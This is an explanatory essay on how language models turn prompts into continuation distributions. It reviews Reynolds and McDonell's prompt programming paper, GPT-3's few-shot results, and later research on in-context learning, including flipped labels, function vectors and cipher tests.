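# Prompts as programs: whose continuation does a language model write?

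## What does a language model do when it is given a prompt?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and works out what text is likely to follow it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, and most people control them by writing in ordinary language. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, called this prompt programming and treated it as programming in natural language. They warned that the model's response is something any of a great many people might have written next, and may not be what the user had in mind.

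Knowing what a model computes helps in judging either the idea or the warning. A small example makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

### From a prompt to a continuation

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token.

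*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution over next tokens, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The model gives every token that could come next a probability, which depends on all the tokens so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the number e to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model does the same over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more.

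That covers one token. For a longer continuation, the probabilities multiply. Put "all" at the end of the prompt and run the model again, and in the textbook's example "the" now has probability 0.77. Suppose that after "So long and thanks for all the" the word "fish" has probability 0.90. Then

P("all the fish" | prompt) = 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30.

The same calculation gives a probability for "your kind help", or for any other text. The continuation distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for every text that could follow a given prompt. As texts get longer, the probability quickly spreads over many more of them. If each token of a hundred-token reply had probability one half, that exact reply would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰. A prompt therefore seldom has a single continuation, and each run of the model draws one from the distribution.

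The program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes a new distribution and picks again. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can bring a different answer each time. If the program instead takes the most likely token at every step, the same prompt always gives the same text. Jurafsky and Martin say that such text is generic and often repetitive. With plain sampling, by contrast, each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that the program picks one often enough to produce weird sentences.

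The usual compromise is to adjust the temperature, a number by which the program divides the scores before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely, with "all" at 0.27 and "that" at 0.23. The order of the four words stays the same at every temperature. This matters when someone wants a model to produce a particular person's words. If that person would have written "your", lowering the temperature towards zero makes the model very unlikely to produce it.

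### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a large language model mainly on text from the web, along with more carefully chosen material such as books. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues drew 60% of the training mix from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's snapshots of the web. Another 22% came from pages the developers had found by following links, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia (figures rounded). The model was trained on 300 billion tokens. A person who wrote a thousand words a day for fifty years would produce about 18 million words, so matching that amount of text would take roughly ten thousand such writers. Most people who write on the web produce far less, so the actual number of writers must be much larger.

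A language model is seldom told who wrote the documents it trains on. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) notes that in standard training, models process all documents as equivalent samples. A joke about Apple's chief executive Tim Cook ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") arrives in the same form as a biography of him. Gao and colleagues put the address of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training, and their model matched the performance of an ordinary one while using a third less data. But a web address identifies only the site, which may have thousands of contributors. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested other labels, including scores for a document's quality and descriptions of its topic and format, but not the author's name. In ordinary training, then, an author's name reaches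 the model only where it appears in the text itself, as a byline or a signature.

Even so, a model's internal activity carries some information about who wrote a text, even when no label names the writer. Fan and colleagues also took articles by 13 writers for the *Guardian*, ran at most the first hundred tokens of each through their models, and trained a small classifier to identify the writer from the network's internal activity. Using activity from the later layers, the classifier got every test article right. Fan and colleagues call the task relatively straightforward, and 13 newspaper writers cover far less variety than the whole web.

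During training, the program computes a loss at each position in the text, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.82 if that token was "all", which had probability 0.44, and 2.53 if it was "that", which had probability 0.08. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

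It is worth working out what brings it down furthest. Suppose the same opening words occur in a hundred documents, and sixty of the writers went on in one way and forty in another. A model that puts a probability of 0.99 on the majority's version has an average loss of 1.85, because it pays so heavily for the other forty. A model that puts 0.60 on it has an average loss of 0.67, and no other number does better. So the loss rewards a model for matching the split among the writers. It does not reward picking the best of them, or the most truthful. (Long passages hardly ever recur word for word, so a real model has to generalise from similar ones, and its probabilities are only estimates.)

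A model that has had only this training is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may write five more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper. Developers therefore usually train the model further, first on instructions paired with suitable responses and then on pairs of responses that people have ranked, until it follows instructions and answers as an assistant. This extra training shifts the model's continuation distribution, and the result is called a post-trained model. Nearly all the models people use in 2026 are post-trained. According to OpenAI's *babbage-002* page, the company's GPT base models "are not trained with instruction following", and most customers should use something else. OpenAI scheduled babbage-002 and the larger davinci-002 to shut down on September 28, 2026, and recommended post-trained models as replacements, according to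 its *Deprecations* list.

With a post-trained model, the prompt is also usually longer than what the user types. The company that runs the service puts its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and users normally don't see them. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. The model continues the system prompt and the user's text as a single prompt.

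### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

Sorting prompts by how many solved examples they contain became common with GPT-3, a base model. Before 2020, getting a language model to do a new task typically meant fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands, or hundreds of thousands, of solved examples of that task. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a large enough model could do a new task from the prompt alone. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and tested them on more than two dozen existing datasets and some new tasks they devised.

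Each task came in three forms. A zero-shot prompt contained an instruction and no solved examples. A one-shot prompt added one example. A few-shot prompt contained as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The examples were just more text before the question, and any improvement they produced came from changing the probabilities of the text that followed.

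They mostly worked for the largest model, and sometimes the effect was large. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where BLEU measures overlap with human translations.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
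| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Brown and colleagues interpreted the gains as a kind of learning, which they called in-context learning. Their best evidence was the fourth row, where the model had to turn a string like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". The model could rarely do this without examples, and such an artificial task was unlikely to have appeared in the training text, although they could not confirm that. They inferred that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts also often grew with the size of the model, which suggested to them that larger models were better at picking up a task from its context.

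They were more careful in the text than in their title, though. In a footnote they left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training, and they later listed this uncertainty among the work's limitations. They guessed that the answer varies by task. The model might well learn unscrambling from scratch, but it must have learned French during training, because the 64 sentence pairs in the few-shot prompt are too few to teach a language. Reynolds and McDonell later went much further, arguing that examples mostly point the model to a task it has already learned.

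Two of the findings on GPT-3 are hard to describe as a lack of skill. In the LAMBADA test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. An ordinary prompt doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow and end the sentence, so the model also gives probability to other good continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank exercises, and accuracy rose by ten points when the prompt included several examples. With only one example, it fell below the zero-shot score, perhaps, they thought, because a single example is not enough to establish the pattern.

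"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports that when GPT-3 was given a plausible first sentence of a news story, it often continued as though the sentence were a tweet, with invented replies and follow-up tweets. This is a reasonable continuation, since many people on the web write such sentences in tweets. When the prompt contained three earlier news articles followed by the title and subtitle of the next, GPT-3 reliably produced short articles. It could already write in the style of a newspaper, but the first sentence alone didn't establish what sort of text it belonged to or who was writing it.

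In that example, Brown and colleagues wanted a task done. Any competent reporter's version of the article would have been fine, just as any good translation of a French sentence usually is, whoever the translator. Much everyday use of language models is like this, and a prompt for it succeeds if the model does the intended task.

But a user may want the words of one particular person (the target person), such as a survey respondent's answer to a question or a novelist's next paragraph. This is much harder to achieve with a prompt. A model can write a kind, well-phrased letter of condolence that is nothing like the one the user's grandmother would have written.

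## What did Reynolds and McDonell argue in 2021?

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published their paper less than a year after GPT-3's release. They thought the usual tests underestimated the model. A tester would give it a bare question or a set of solved examples and treat its score as a measure of what it could do. Reynolds and McDonell pointed out that a bad prompt could also cause a low score. Their paper, which they called exploratory, is mostly advice on writing prompts, supported by samples of GPT-3's output and one translation experiment.

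### A prompt as the first half of a text

Reynolds and McDonell base their advice on what the model learns to imitate. People wrote nearly all of the training text, so a model approximates how people write. It predicts which word comes next, given that a human wrote the words so far.

*Methods of Prompt Programming*, a longer web version of the paper's second half by one of its two authors, compares learning this function with learning tic-tac-toe from records of human games. A network can learn tic-tac-toe without any theory of the players' minds, because a much simpler rule describes the moves. The web version argues that language is different, because people write about everything they can put into words. To predict the next line of a conversation between two physicists, a model needs some grasp of physics and of what each of them is trying to get across. GPT-3 had learned the function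 only in part, but well enough to handle cultural references and characters with complicated motives.

Someone who wants a certain continuation therefore has to find a text that a person would have continued that way. A request may work, since people often do what others ask of them in writing. But a request to translate a sentence also appears in language exercises, where a blank line follows it instead of a translation. Reynolds and McDonell compare prompt writing to persuasion, because tone, implication and plausibility all affect what comes next. They recommend an anthropomorphic approach, which means imagining the people who might have written the prompt, not treating the model as a person. Much of the paper is about how the model differs from a person.

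### Direct requests, examples and stand-ins

Reynolds and McDonell describe several ways for a prompt to specify a task. One is direct specification, in which the prompt names the task or otherwise signals it. The simplest example is "Translate French to English". This phrase stands in for an endless list of sentence pairs, but it doesn't explain how to translate, so it works only if the model has already learned to translate. Users can combine such phrases much as programmers combine functions, for instance by asking for a simpler version of a paragraph that also stresses practical uses. A prompt can also signal a task without naming it. For example, a French sentence after the label "French:", followed by the label "English:", shows that a translation should come next.

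Specification by demonstration is few-shot prompting, which suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe. *Methods of Prompt Programming* uses an invented language called Roish as an example. Every word in Roish ends in "ro", so "models" becomes "modelsro". The prompt includes one translated sentence to convey the rule, then ends with a new English sentence and a blank line for its Roish translation.

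Specification by proxy uses a well-known character or situation in place of a long description. A user with a moral question could describe what sort of answer would be acceptable, or could ask what Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand would say. The name implies opinions and assumptions that would otherwise take paragraphs to explain. A situation can do the same. Suppose a user wants the model to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes. If the prompt asks for this directly, the model might write a comic dialogue in which one speaker finds fault with everything and grows increasingly exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies the right behaviour, and the model is more likely to keep it up.

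Proxies are the part of the paper closest to the problem of reproducing one person's words, but it is easy to read too much into them. The web version discusses a prompt in which J. R. R. Tolkien rewrites a passage about a poor orphan as high fantasy. Its author says that the prompt is a direct specification if the user wants a passage that Tolkien would have written, but that Tolkien is a proxy if the user only wants some high fantasy. In GPT-3's version, the heroine grows up in "the village of Arse" and spends part of her childhood in a platinum cage. This is acceptable as fantasy, particularly since the prompt called for a parody, but it is a poor prediction of what Tolkien would have written. The author also says that GPT-3 can simulate well-known figures better than most humans can, but does not measure how closely a simulated Gandhi agrees with the real one.

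Except for novelties like Roish, these methods mostly use abilities the model already has. Reynolds and McDonell thought few-shot prompts often do too. They called this task location, because the examples only direct the model to a task it has already learned. If they were right, a well-written prompt with no examples should sometimes work as well as one with many.

### The French-English experiment

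They tested this on translation from French to English, one of the tasks on which Brown and colleagues had found large gains from examples. The measure was BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one and counts the words and short phrases they share. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼.

Here p₁ is the fraction of single words in the machine's translation that also occur in the human one, p₂ is the same fraction for sequences of two words, and so on up to four. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score if the machine's translation is too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

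Suppose the human translation is "My dog is afraid of the neighbour's cat" and the machine's is "My dog is scared of the neighbour's cat". Seven of the machine's eight words match, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. Multiplying the four fractions gives 0.0625, whose fourth root is 0.5, so a perfectly good translation gets a BLEU score of 50. A score in the thirties is therefore quite respectable. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set before calculating the score.

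Reynolds and McDonell tested prompts on two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. They first reproduced the prompts that Brown and colleagues had used, then tried their own. The reproduced zero-shot prompt was the question "What is the English translation of", followed by the French sentence and the letter A for the answer. Of their own prompts, the simple colon prompt used the labels "French:" and "English:", and the master translator prompt described a masterful translator about to render the French phrase flawlessly into English. The last row below shows OpenAI's published scores with 64-example prompts for models of the sizes that Reynolds and McDonell believed Babbage and Curie to be.

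| Prompt | Babbage (smaller) | Curie (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, reproduced | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt with 10 examples, reproduced | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon, zero-shot | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Master translator, zero-shot | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published score, 64 examples | 36.4 | 38.3 |

The clearest result is how much the wording mattered. Replacing OpenAI's question with two labels raised Curie's score by 14.6 points, although neither prompt contained a solved example. Curie must therefore have been able to translate French far better than its score of 18.7 with the question suggested. Adding an example to the colon prompt then lowered the score by more than five points on both models. This is hard to reconcile with the view that examples teach the model the task, since one example should hardly leave it worse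 at the task than none. Reynolds and McDonell attribute the drop partly to the example's content leaking into the translation of the next sentence.

Reynolds and McDonell make a larger claim in the paper's abstract, that zero-shot prompts "can significantly outperform few-shot prompts". The evidence for this is more mixed. The colon prompt scored higher than the reproduced 10-example prompt on Curie but lower on Babbage. The master translator prompt beat the 10-example prompt on both models, though by only 1.4 points on Babbage. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples were higher than any Reynolds and McDonell got without examples, by five points on Curie and almost ten on Babbage.

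Part of this comparison rests on a guess, because OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of Babbage and Curie. Reynolds and McDonell assumed they had 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, later ran both on several benchmarks and compared the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. Babbage scored close to the model with 1.3 billion weights, and Curie close to the one with 6.7 billion. On the LAMBADA test, for example, Babbage scored 62.4% and the 1.3-billion model 63.6%. EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive but not ironclad. It seems to match OpenAI's own index of models, which a post on the company's developer forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes as giving 1 billion for Babbage and 6.7 billion for Curie.

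With the sizes corrected, the published scores to beat are 32.2 for Babbage and 36.4 for Curie. Prompts with 64 examples still score higher than the colon prompt, but on Curie the lead shrinks to about three points.

The reproduced scores also don't closely match the original ones. With one example, OpenAI's models of these sizes had scored 27.0 and 31.6, but Reynolds and McDonell's reproduction got only 25.1 and 27.9 with ten, so the few-shot prompt that the colon prompt beat on Curie was unusually weak. The zero-shot scores differ in the opposite direction, since the published figure for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is 3.6 and Babbage scored 15.9.

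Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, the model often didn't attempt a translation. It wrote another French sentence instead, or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. BLEU scores don't show how often this happened, because they combine all the outputs into one number. If Curie translated equally well under both prompts whenever it tried, and its other outputs shared nothing with the human translations, it would have had to skip about 44% of the sentences under OpenAI's prompt to account for the whole drop from 33.3 to 18.7. Nobody counted, so the true share is unknown. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that benchmarks report scores both with and without such failures. They predicted that with the failures excluded, zero-shot and 64-example prompts would score about the same and one-example prompts would score worse than either, but they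 did not test this.

So the experiment is good evidence that a poorly worded prompt can hide a skill, but weak evidence that examples add nothing more. It covers only one task, which favours Reynolds and McDonell's argument because even Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 already knew French. It doesn't test Brown and colleagues' best case for learning from the prompt, the task involving words with stray symbols. Other researchers later tested task location more directly, on a wider range of tasks.

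### Any person, and a person

Someone writing a workbook might reasonably put the underscores after a translation question. In Section 4.5 of the paper, Reynolds and McDonell generalise from cases like this, warning that anyone who thinks of GPT-3 as a human writer will misunderstand its probabilities. These are "not a distribution over ways a person would continue that prompt" but one over "the ways any person could continue that prompt".

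The difference is easiest to see with an open-ended prompt, such as "The best thing about living here is". A person who writes this lives in a particular place, so she might waver between the beach and the neighbours, but she wouldn't praise the ski slopes in one draft and the surfing in the next. The model has only the prompt to work from. Its continuation distribution includes what a skier in the Alps or a surfer in Portugal might write, and what a novelist might have a bored teenager say sarcastically. Each run produces one of these, so several runs may not fit together as one person's views, even if each is believable alone. Reynolds and McDonell describe the model as resembling a superposition of authors, using a term from physics for a system that is in several states at once. They present this as an observation and don't derive it from how the model computes probabilities.

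The word "could" matters as much as "any", because even if there were only one possible writer, she might be writing an email, a joke or an exam question. For a task such as translation, uncertainty about the writer's situation is a bigger problem than uncertainty about her identity, because the user mainly needs the model not to continue the text as a workbook.

Reynolds and McDonell's main practical advice is therefore to write a prompt that unwanted continuations don't fit. People usually stop once a prompt fits the continuation they want, but the same prompt can fit many unwanted ones equally well. Reynolds and McDonell call their approach subtractive because the writer starts with everything the model might produce and takes things away.

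Reynolds and McDonell work through an example with an odd French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi" and later mentions a wax of language. Each change to the prompt rules out some of the ways the model could continue in French.

| Version of the prompt | What could still follow |
|---|---|
| "Translate French to English:" and then the sentence | Another French sentence, which is the most common failure |
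| A line break after the sentence | More French, since the passage to translate may run over several lines |
| "Translate this French sentence to English" as the instruction | More French, but less often |
| Quotation marks around the sentence | More French, if the passage is a dialogue with several quoted parts |
| The sentence after the label "French:", then the label "English:" | An English translation, on any reasonable reading |

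The last version is the colon prompt from the experiment. Reynolds and McDonell give no probabilities for the earlier versions, so they base the ranking on their experience with GPT-3 and on reasoning about what each prompt allows. The jump from 18.7 to 33.3 on Curie fits that reasoning, although the lower-scoring prompt was OpenAI's question and not one of the versions in this table.

They explain few-shot prompts in the same way. After a dozen French sentences, each with its translation, almost any document would continue with another translation. After one such pair, a change of subject is much less surprising. Brown and colleagues had given a similar explanation of GPT-3's LAMBADA scores. On this account, examples work by ruling out alternatives, and a well-chosen label may rule out the same ones in fewer words.

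Even the tightest version of the prompt allows several different translations. "My body is a transformer of the self" is a fair translation of the opening words, and so is "My body is a converter of itself". Another translator might notice that *transformateur* can also mean an electrical transformer and try to keep the pun. All of these continue the label "English:" equally well. The prompt has narrowed the distribution to one task, but many different translators could have written the continuation. This was a complete success for Reynolds and McDonell, who wanted a prompt that produces the intended behaviour and nothing else. A user who wanted the words of one particular translator would have to narrow the distribution much further.

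Reynolds and McDonell advised constraining prompts to narrow the output to a task. They did not test whether adding details to a prompt brings the output closer to a real person's answers or writing. Their logic seems to extend to a target person, with the prompt ruling out everything that person wouldn't write. But while two labels were enough to stop the model from writing more French, it is far from clear what would rule out every translator except the target.

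### Thinking before answering

According to the paper, the second big difference between GPT-3 and a human writer is that people do a lot of thinking that doesn't appear in their final text. A student taking a multiple-choice exam may rephrase the question, cross out two options and do a sum in the margin, then give only "C" as the answer. If a prompt requires the letter immediately, the model has to choose it in a single pass through the network. GPT-3's scores on some sections of a large multi-subject exam were barely better than guessing. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that requiring an immediate answer was partly responsible, given how much the model seemed to know when it wrote freely.

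Their remedy was to have the model write out its working, so that it can draw on each step in the next. An opening such as "For a problem like this," is often enough to start it off. They stress that the answer has to come last, because if the model gives it first, the text that follows is likely to justify that answer whether or not it is right. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so the advice has held up well.

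Letting the model write freely makes it harder to know when it has finished. To solve this, Reynolds and McDonell used GPT-3 to calculate, after every token, how likely the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is" was to come next. When the probability peaked, they stopped the model, inserted the phrase and let it complete the sentence.

The other difficulty was the work of writing a separate prompt for each problem, which usually does better than a general one. Reynolds and McDonell therefore proposed metaprompts, which are general openings that lead the model to write the specific part itself. A metaprompt can be as short as "This problem asks us to", after which the most likely continuation is a statement of what the problem requires. It can also be a template with blanks for the model to fill in. The fixed text between the blanks keeps the model on task.

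The paper illustrates metaprompts with output from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, at a temperature of 0. One problem is to find f(f(3)) if f(x) = x*x, and the metaprompt is "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 wrote that f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27, then added that f(3) is 9, "so f(f(3)) = 27". The correct answer is 9*9 = 81. The model stated the correct value of f(3) only after it had written 27, and then repeated the wrong answer. This is very close to the rationalising that the paper warns about, although the example was meant to show how to prevent it.

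The web version marks the answer, 27, as wrong. A footnote explains that the author first thought it was correct and that nobody pointed out the mistake for months. The correction dates from November 2021. The mistake is understandable because the working looks like something a careless student would hand in. We should expect such work from a model of how people write, since careless students write too and the prompt did nothing to exclude them.

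Another example in the paper is a question from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, about which pair of words has the same relationship as "braggart" and "modesty". GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan, which is all the paper prints. In the rest of the answer, which the web version includes, GPT-3 wrote for one pair after another that both words were nouns, ruled out the right answer ("fledgling" and "experience") and chose "invalid" and "malady". The web version gives seven trials of metaprompts on questions with a known answer, and GPT-3 got two right. These trials are illustrations, not a benchmark, and they don't show that metaprompts made GPT-3 reliable.

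### The Expert Generator

The most elaborate metaprompt is a short story. The narrator types a question into a machine called the Expert Generator, which can find the person best qualified to answer it, "dead or alive, real or fictional". The model fills in the kind of expert needed, then the name on the screen, then the expert's reply. The story combines a metaprompt with a proxy, since the model names the expert it will answer as. For "Why is the sky blue?" GPT-3 named the astronomer Carl Sagan and wrote a correct reply for him, explaining that the atmosphere scatters blue light the most.

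Reynolds and McDonell also asked GPT-3 what humankind should do to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, meaning that a machine as capable as a person would act as people intend. GPT-3 wrote that the expert must be someone who had thought a lot about the problem, and named Elon Musk. The narrator of GPT-3's story is surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, and goes on to list Musk's companies. In the run in the web version, Musk's hologram recommends that humanity merge with artificial intelligence by uploading everyone's consciousness.

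The prompt explicitly asked for the most qualified person, but the model gives each possible name a probability of coming next in a text like this one rather than searching for qualified people. Musk's warnings about AI had been in the news for years, and many people would have thought of him first. Far fewer could have named an alignment researcher, and in 2020 little of the web was about such researchers. The word "qualified" therefore changed which names were likely, but it did so according to the common idea of a qualified person. Because the temperature was 0, less common answers had no chance to appear.

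For the f(f(3)) problem, GPT-3 named John von Neumann, a great twentieth-century mathematician. This was a better choice, but when the narrator asked him the question, he "stared at me silently". The narrator asked again and he stared again, and this repeated until the text broke off. A story that names a brilliant mathematician doesn't necessarily go on to include any mathematics.

### What the web version changed

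*Methods of Prompt Programming* keeps most of the argument but is more moderate about examples. Some readers had concluded from the paper that zero-shot prompts are always better, to which the author replies, "Certainly not!" Examples are often the best way to convey a task that needs an unusual format or is hard to put into words. The web version also revises a sentence in section 4.5, which had said that the success of prompts with many examples "may be recast" as a matter of ruling out other continuations, to say that this explains only "a component" of their success. The new wording allows that examples may also teach the model something, and it fits the experiment's results better.

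The web version also describes in more detail how examples can go wrong. The model may treat separate examples as parts of one story, so that a character from the first appears in the third. It may also pick up a pattern that holds only in the examples. The author ran into this when writing prompts for fake Google results. With real results as examples, the model put a Wikipedia page at the top even for searches that no Wikipedia title would match, and a prompt without examples gave more realistic pages. Examples can also distract a model that would have understood a plain description better. Their presence alone can make the output blander, because sentences in a list of examples tend to be more generic than sentences elsewhere.

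Reynolds and McDonell also propose a way to measure whether a change to a prompt helps. If the task has an answer that can be written out word for word, the user can compare the probability the model gives that answer before and after the change. This probability can rise long before the right answer starts to appear in samples, so comparing it shows which parts of a prompt help. The same measurement would also suit a prompt meant to imitate a particular person whose actual words are on record, although the web version proposes it only for tasks.

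For fiction and other open-ended writing, the author relies on more than the prompt. Without intervention, GPT-3's text tends to get worse as it goes on, because each piece of nonsense becomes part of what the model continues. The web version therefore has a person choose the best of, say, three continuations every few sentences and correct the text by hand where needed. A novelist who works this way can end up with pages that sound like her, but this is largely because of her own choices.

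## In what sense is a prompt a program?

Task location, as Reynolds and McDonell described it, treats a prompt much like a function call. A programmer who writes sqrt(2) doesn't explain how to find a square root, because the name is enough. If examples only point to a task, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are correct. The translation experiment couldn't test this prediction.

### Examples with the wrong answers

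In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested models on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They put 16 examples in each prompt and picked the labels (the answers) at random, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". Nearly all the models scored at most five points lower than with correct labels. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and models still usually did much better with randomly labeled examples than with none.

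Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. This is close to Reynolds and McDonell's account, in which examples rule out other continuations.

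But random labels follow no rule, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn a rule from examples that had one. Using well-known datasets is also a problem. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples bring out text the model memorised during training, and do so best without their labels. A model that has memorised a dataset's answers doesn't need correct labels, which may explain part of the result.

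Consistently wrong or meaningless labels make a harder test.

| Labels in the examples | "A wonderful film" | "A tedious mess" | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | The labels' meaning and the pairing |
| Random | either | either | The labels' meaning only |
| Flipped | negative | positive | The pairing, against the labels' meaning |
| Unrelated | foo | bar | The pairing only |

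Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped every label in the prompt's examples but scored the models against the correct labels. A model that ignores the flip keeps its usual score, while one that learns the flipped rule falls below 50%, the score for guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it followed the flipped rule most of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers, and none of the original GPT-3 models scored clearly below 50%.

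Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two abilities involved. Task recognition is working out which familiar task the examples belong to, and task learning is picking up a new pairing of inputs and labels. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by replacing the normal labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1. Recognition was about equally good in models of every size and didn't improve with more examples, while learning improved with both size and examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the normal ones. The same model couldn't follow flipped labels, so learning that "0" means a bad review seems easier than learning that "positive" does.

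Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition. A model that marks bad reviews "0" still needs a concept of a bad review, and using an arbitrary code may itself be a task from its training. But they drew the code at random for each prompt, so at least that part of the task was new, and the model could only have got it from the examples.

With flipped labels, Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the version post-trained on instructions, never did worse than guessing. But Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM with "foo" and "bar" as labels. The extra training apparently made new codes easier to learn and the ordinary meanings of words harder to override. This is an important difference from a programming language, where a programmer can define "positive" to mean anything.

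### A task as a list of numbers

Some researchers have looked for the task inside the model. A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which successive layers revise. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on prompts with solved examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They recorded the average output of each of the model's 448 attention heads at the last token. Then they ran the model on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. In these runs, they replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For each task, they added up the recorded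 averages of the ten most influential heads to get a single vector, which they called a function vector.

They then added this vector to the network's activity while it processed a prompt with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. They counted only questions the model answered correctly when it had ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. When the prompt began with "When I think of the word" and ended with "it usually means", GPT-J almost never supplied an opposite, but with the antonym vector it did so 68% of the time.

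This is good evidence for something like a function call. A vector of a few thousand numbers can't hold a French dictionary, so it must trigger abilities stored elsewhere in the network. Todd and colleagues compare it to the references that programs use to pass functions around. Hendel and colleagues found similar "task vectors" in the same year. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that Hendel's method takes the vector from the model's overall activity rather than from particular heads.

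Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether instructions and examples produce the same vector, as we might expect if both simply located the same function. They extracted vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were the same in the 3-billion-weight Llama models and only four in the 8-billion-weight ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, although in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Instructions and examples therefore seem to reach the same answer by partly different routes, which may be why prompts often work better with both.

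It is also unclear how general the mechanism is. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to trigger tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models when the prompt contained no examples. In the models where they did work, the effective vectors tended to appear only at the colon just before the answer.

### When examples teach something new

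A cipher makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognition alone. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the words in their examples according to a fixed code, so that every "school" might become "apple". For comparison, they also made a version that replaced "school" with a different random word each time. Both versions look like gibberish, but only the first has a code to work out, so if a model does better on the first, that suggests it learned something from the prompt.

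The fixed code usually gave an advantage, though often a small one. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on Amazon reviews with the fixed code and 64.7% with the random one. With 50 examples, the gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.1. On a test of what pronouns refer to, the gap stayed below two points. A model with 70 billion weights was more accurate overall, but its gap was no larger, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that larger models learn better from examples.

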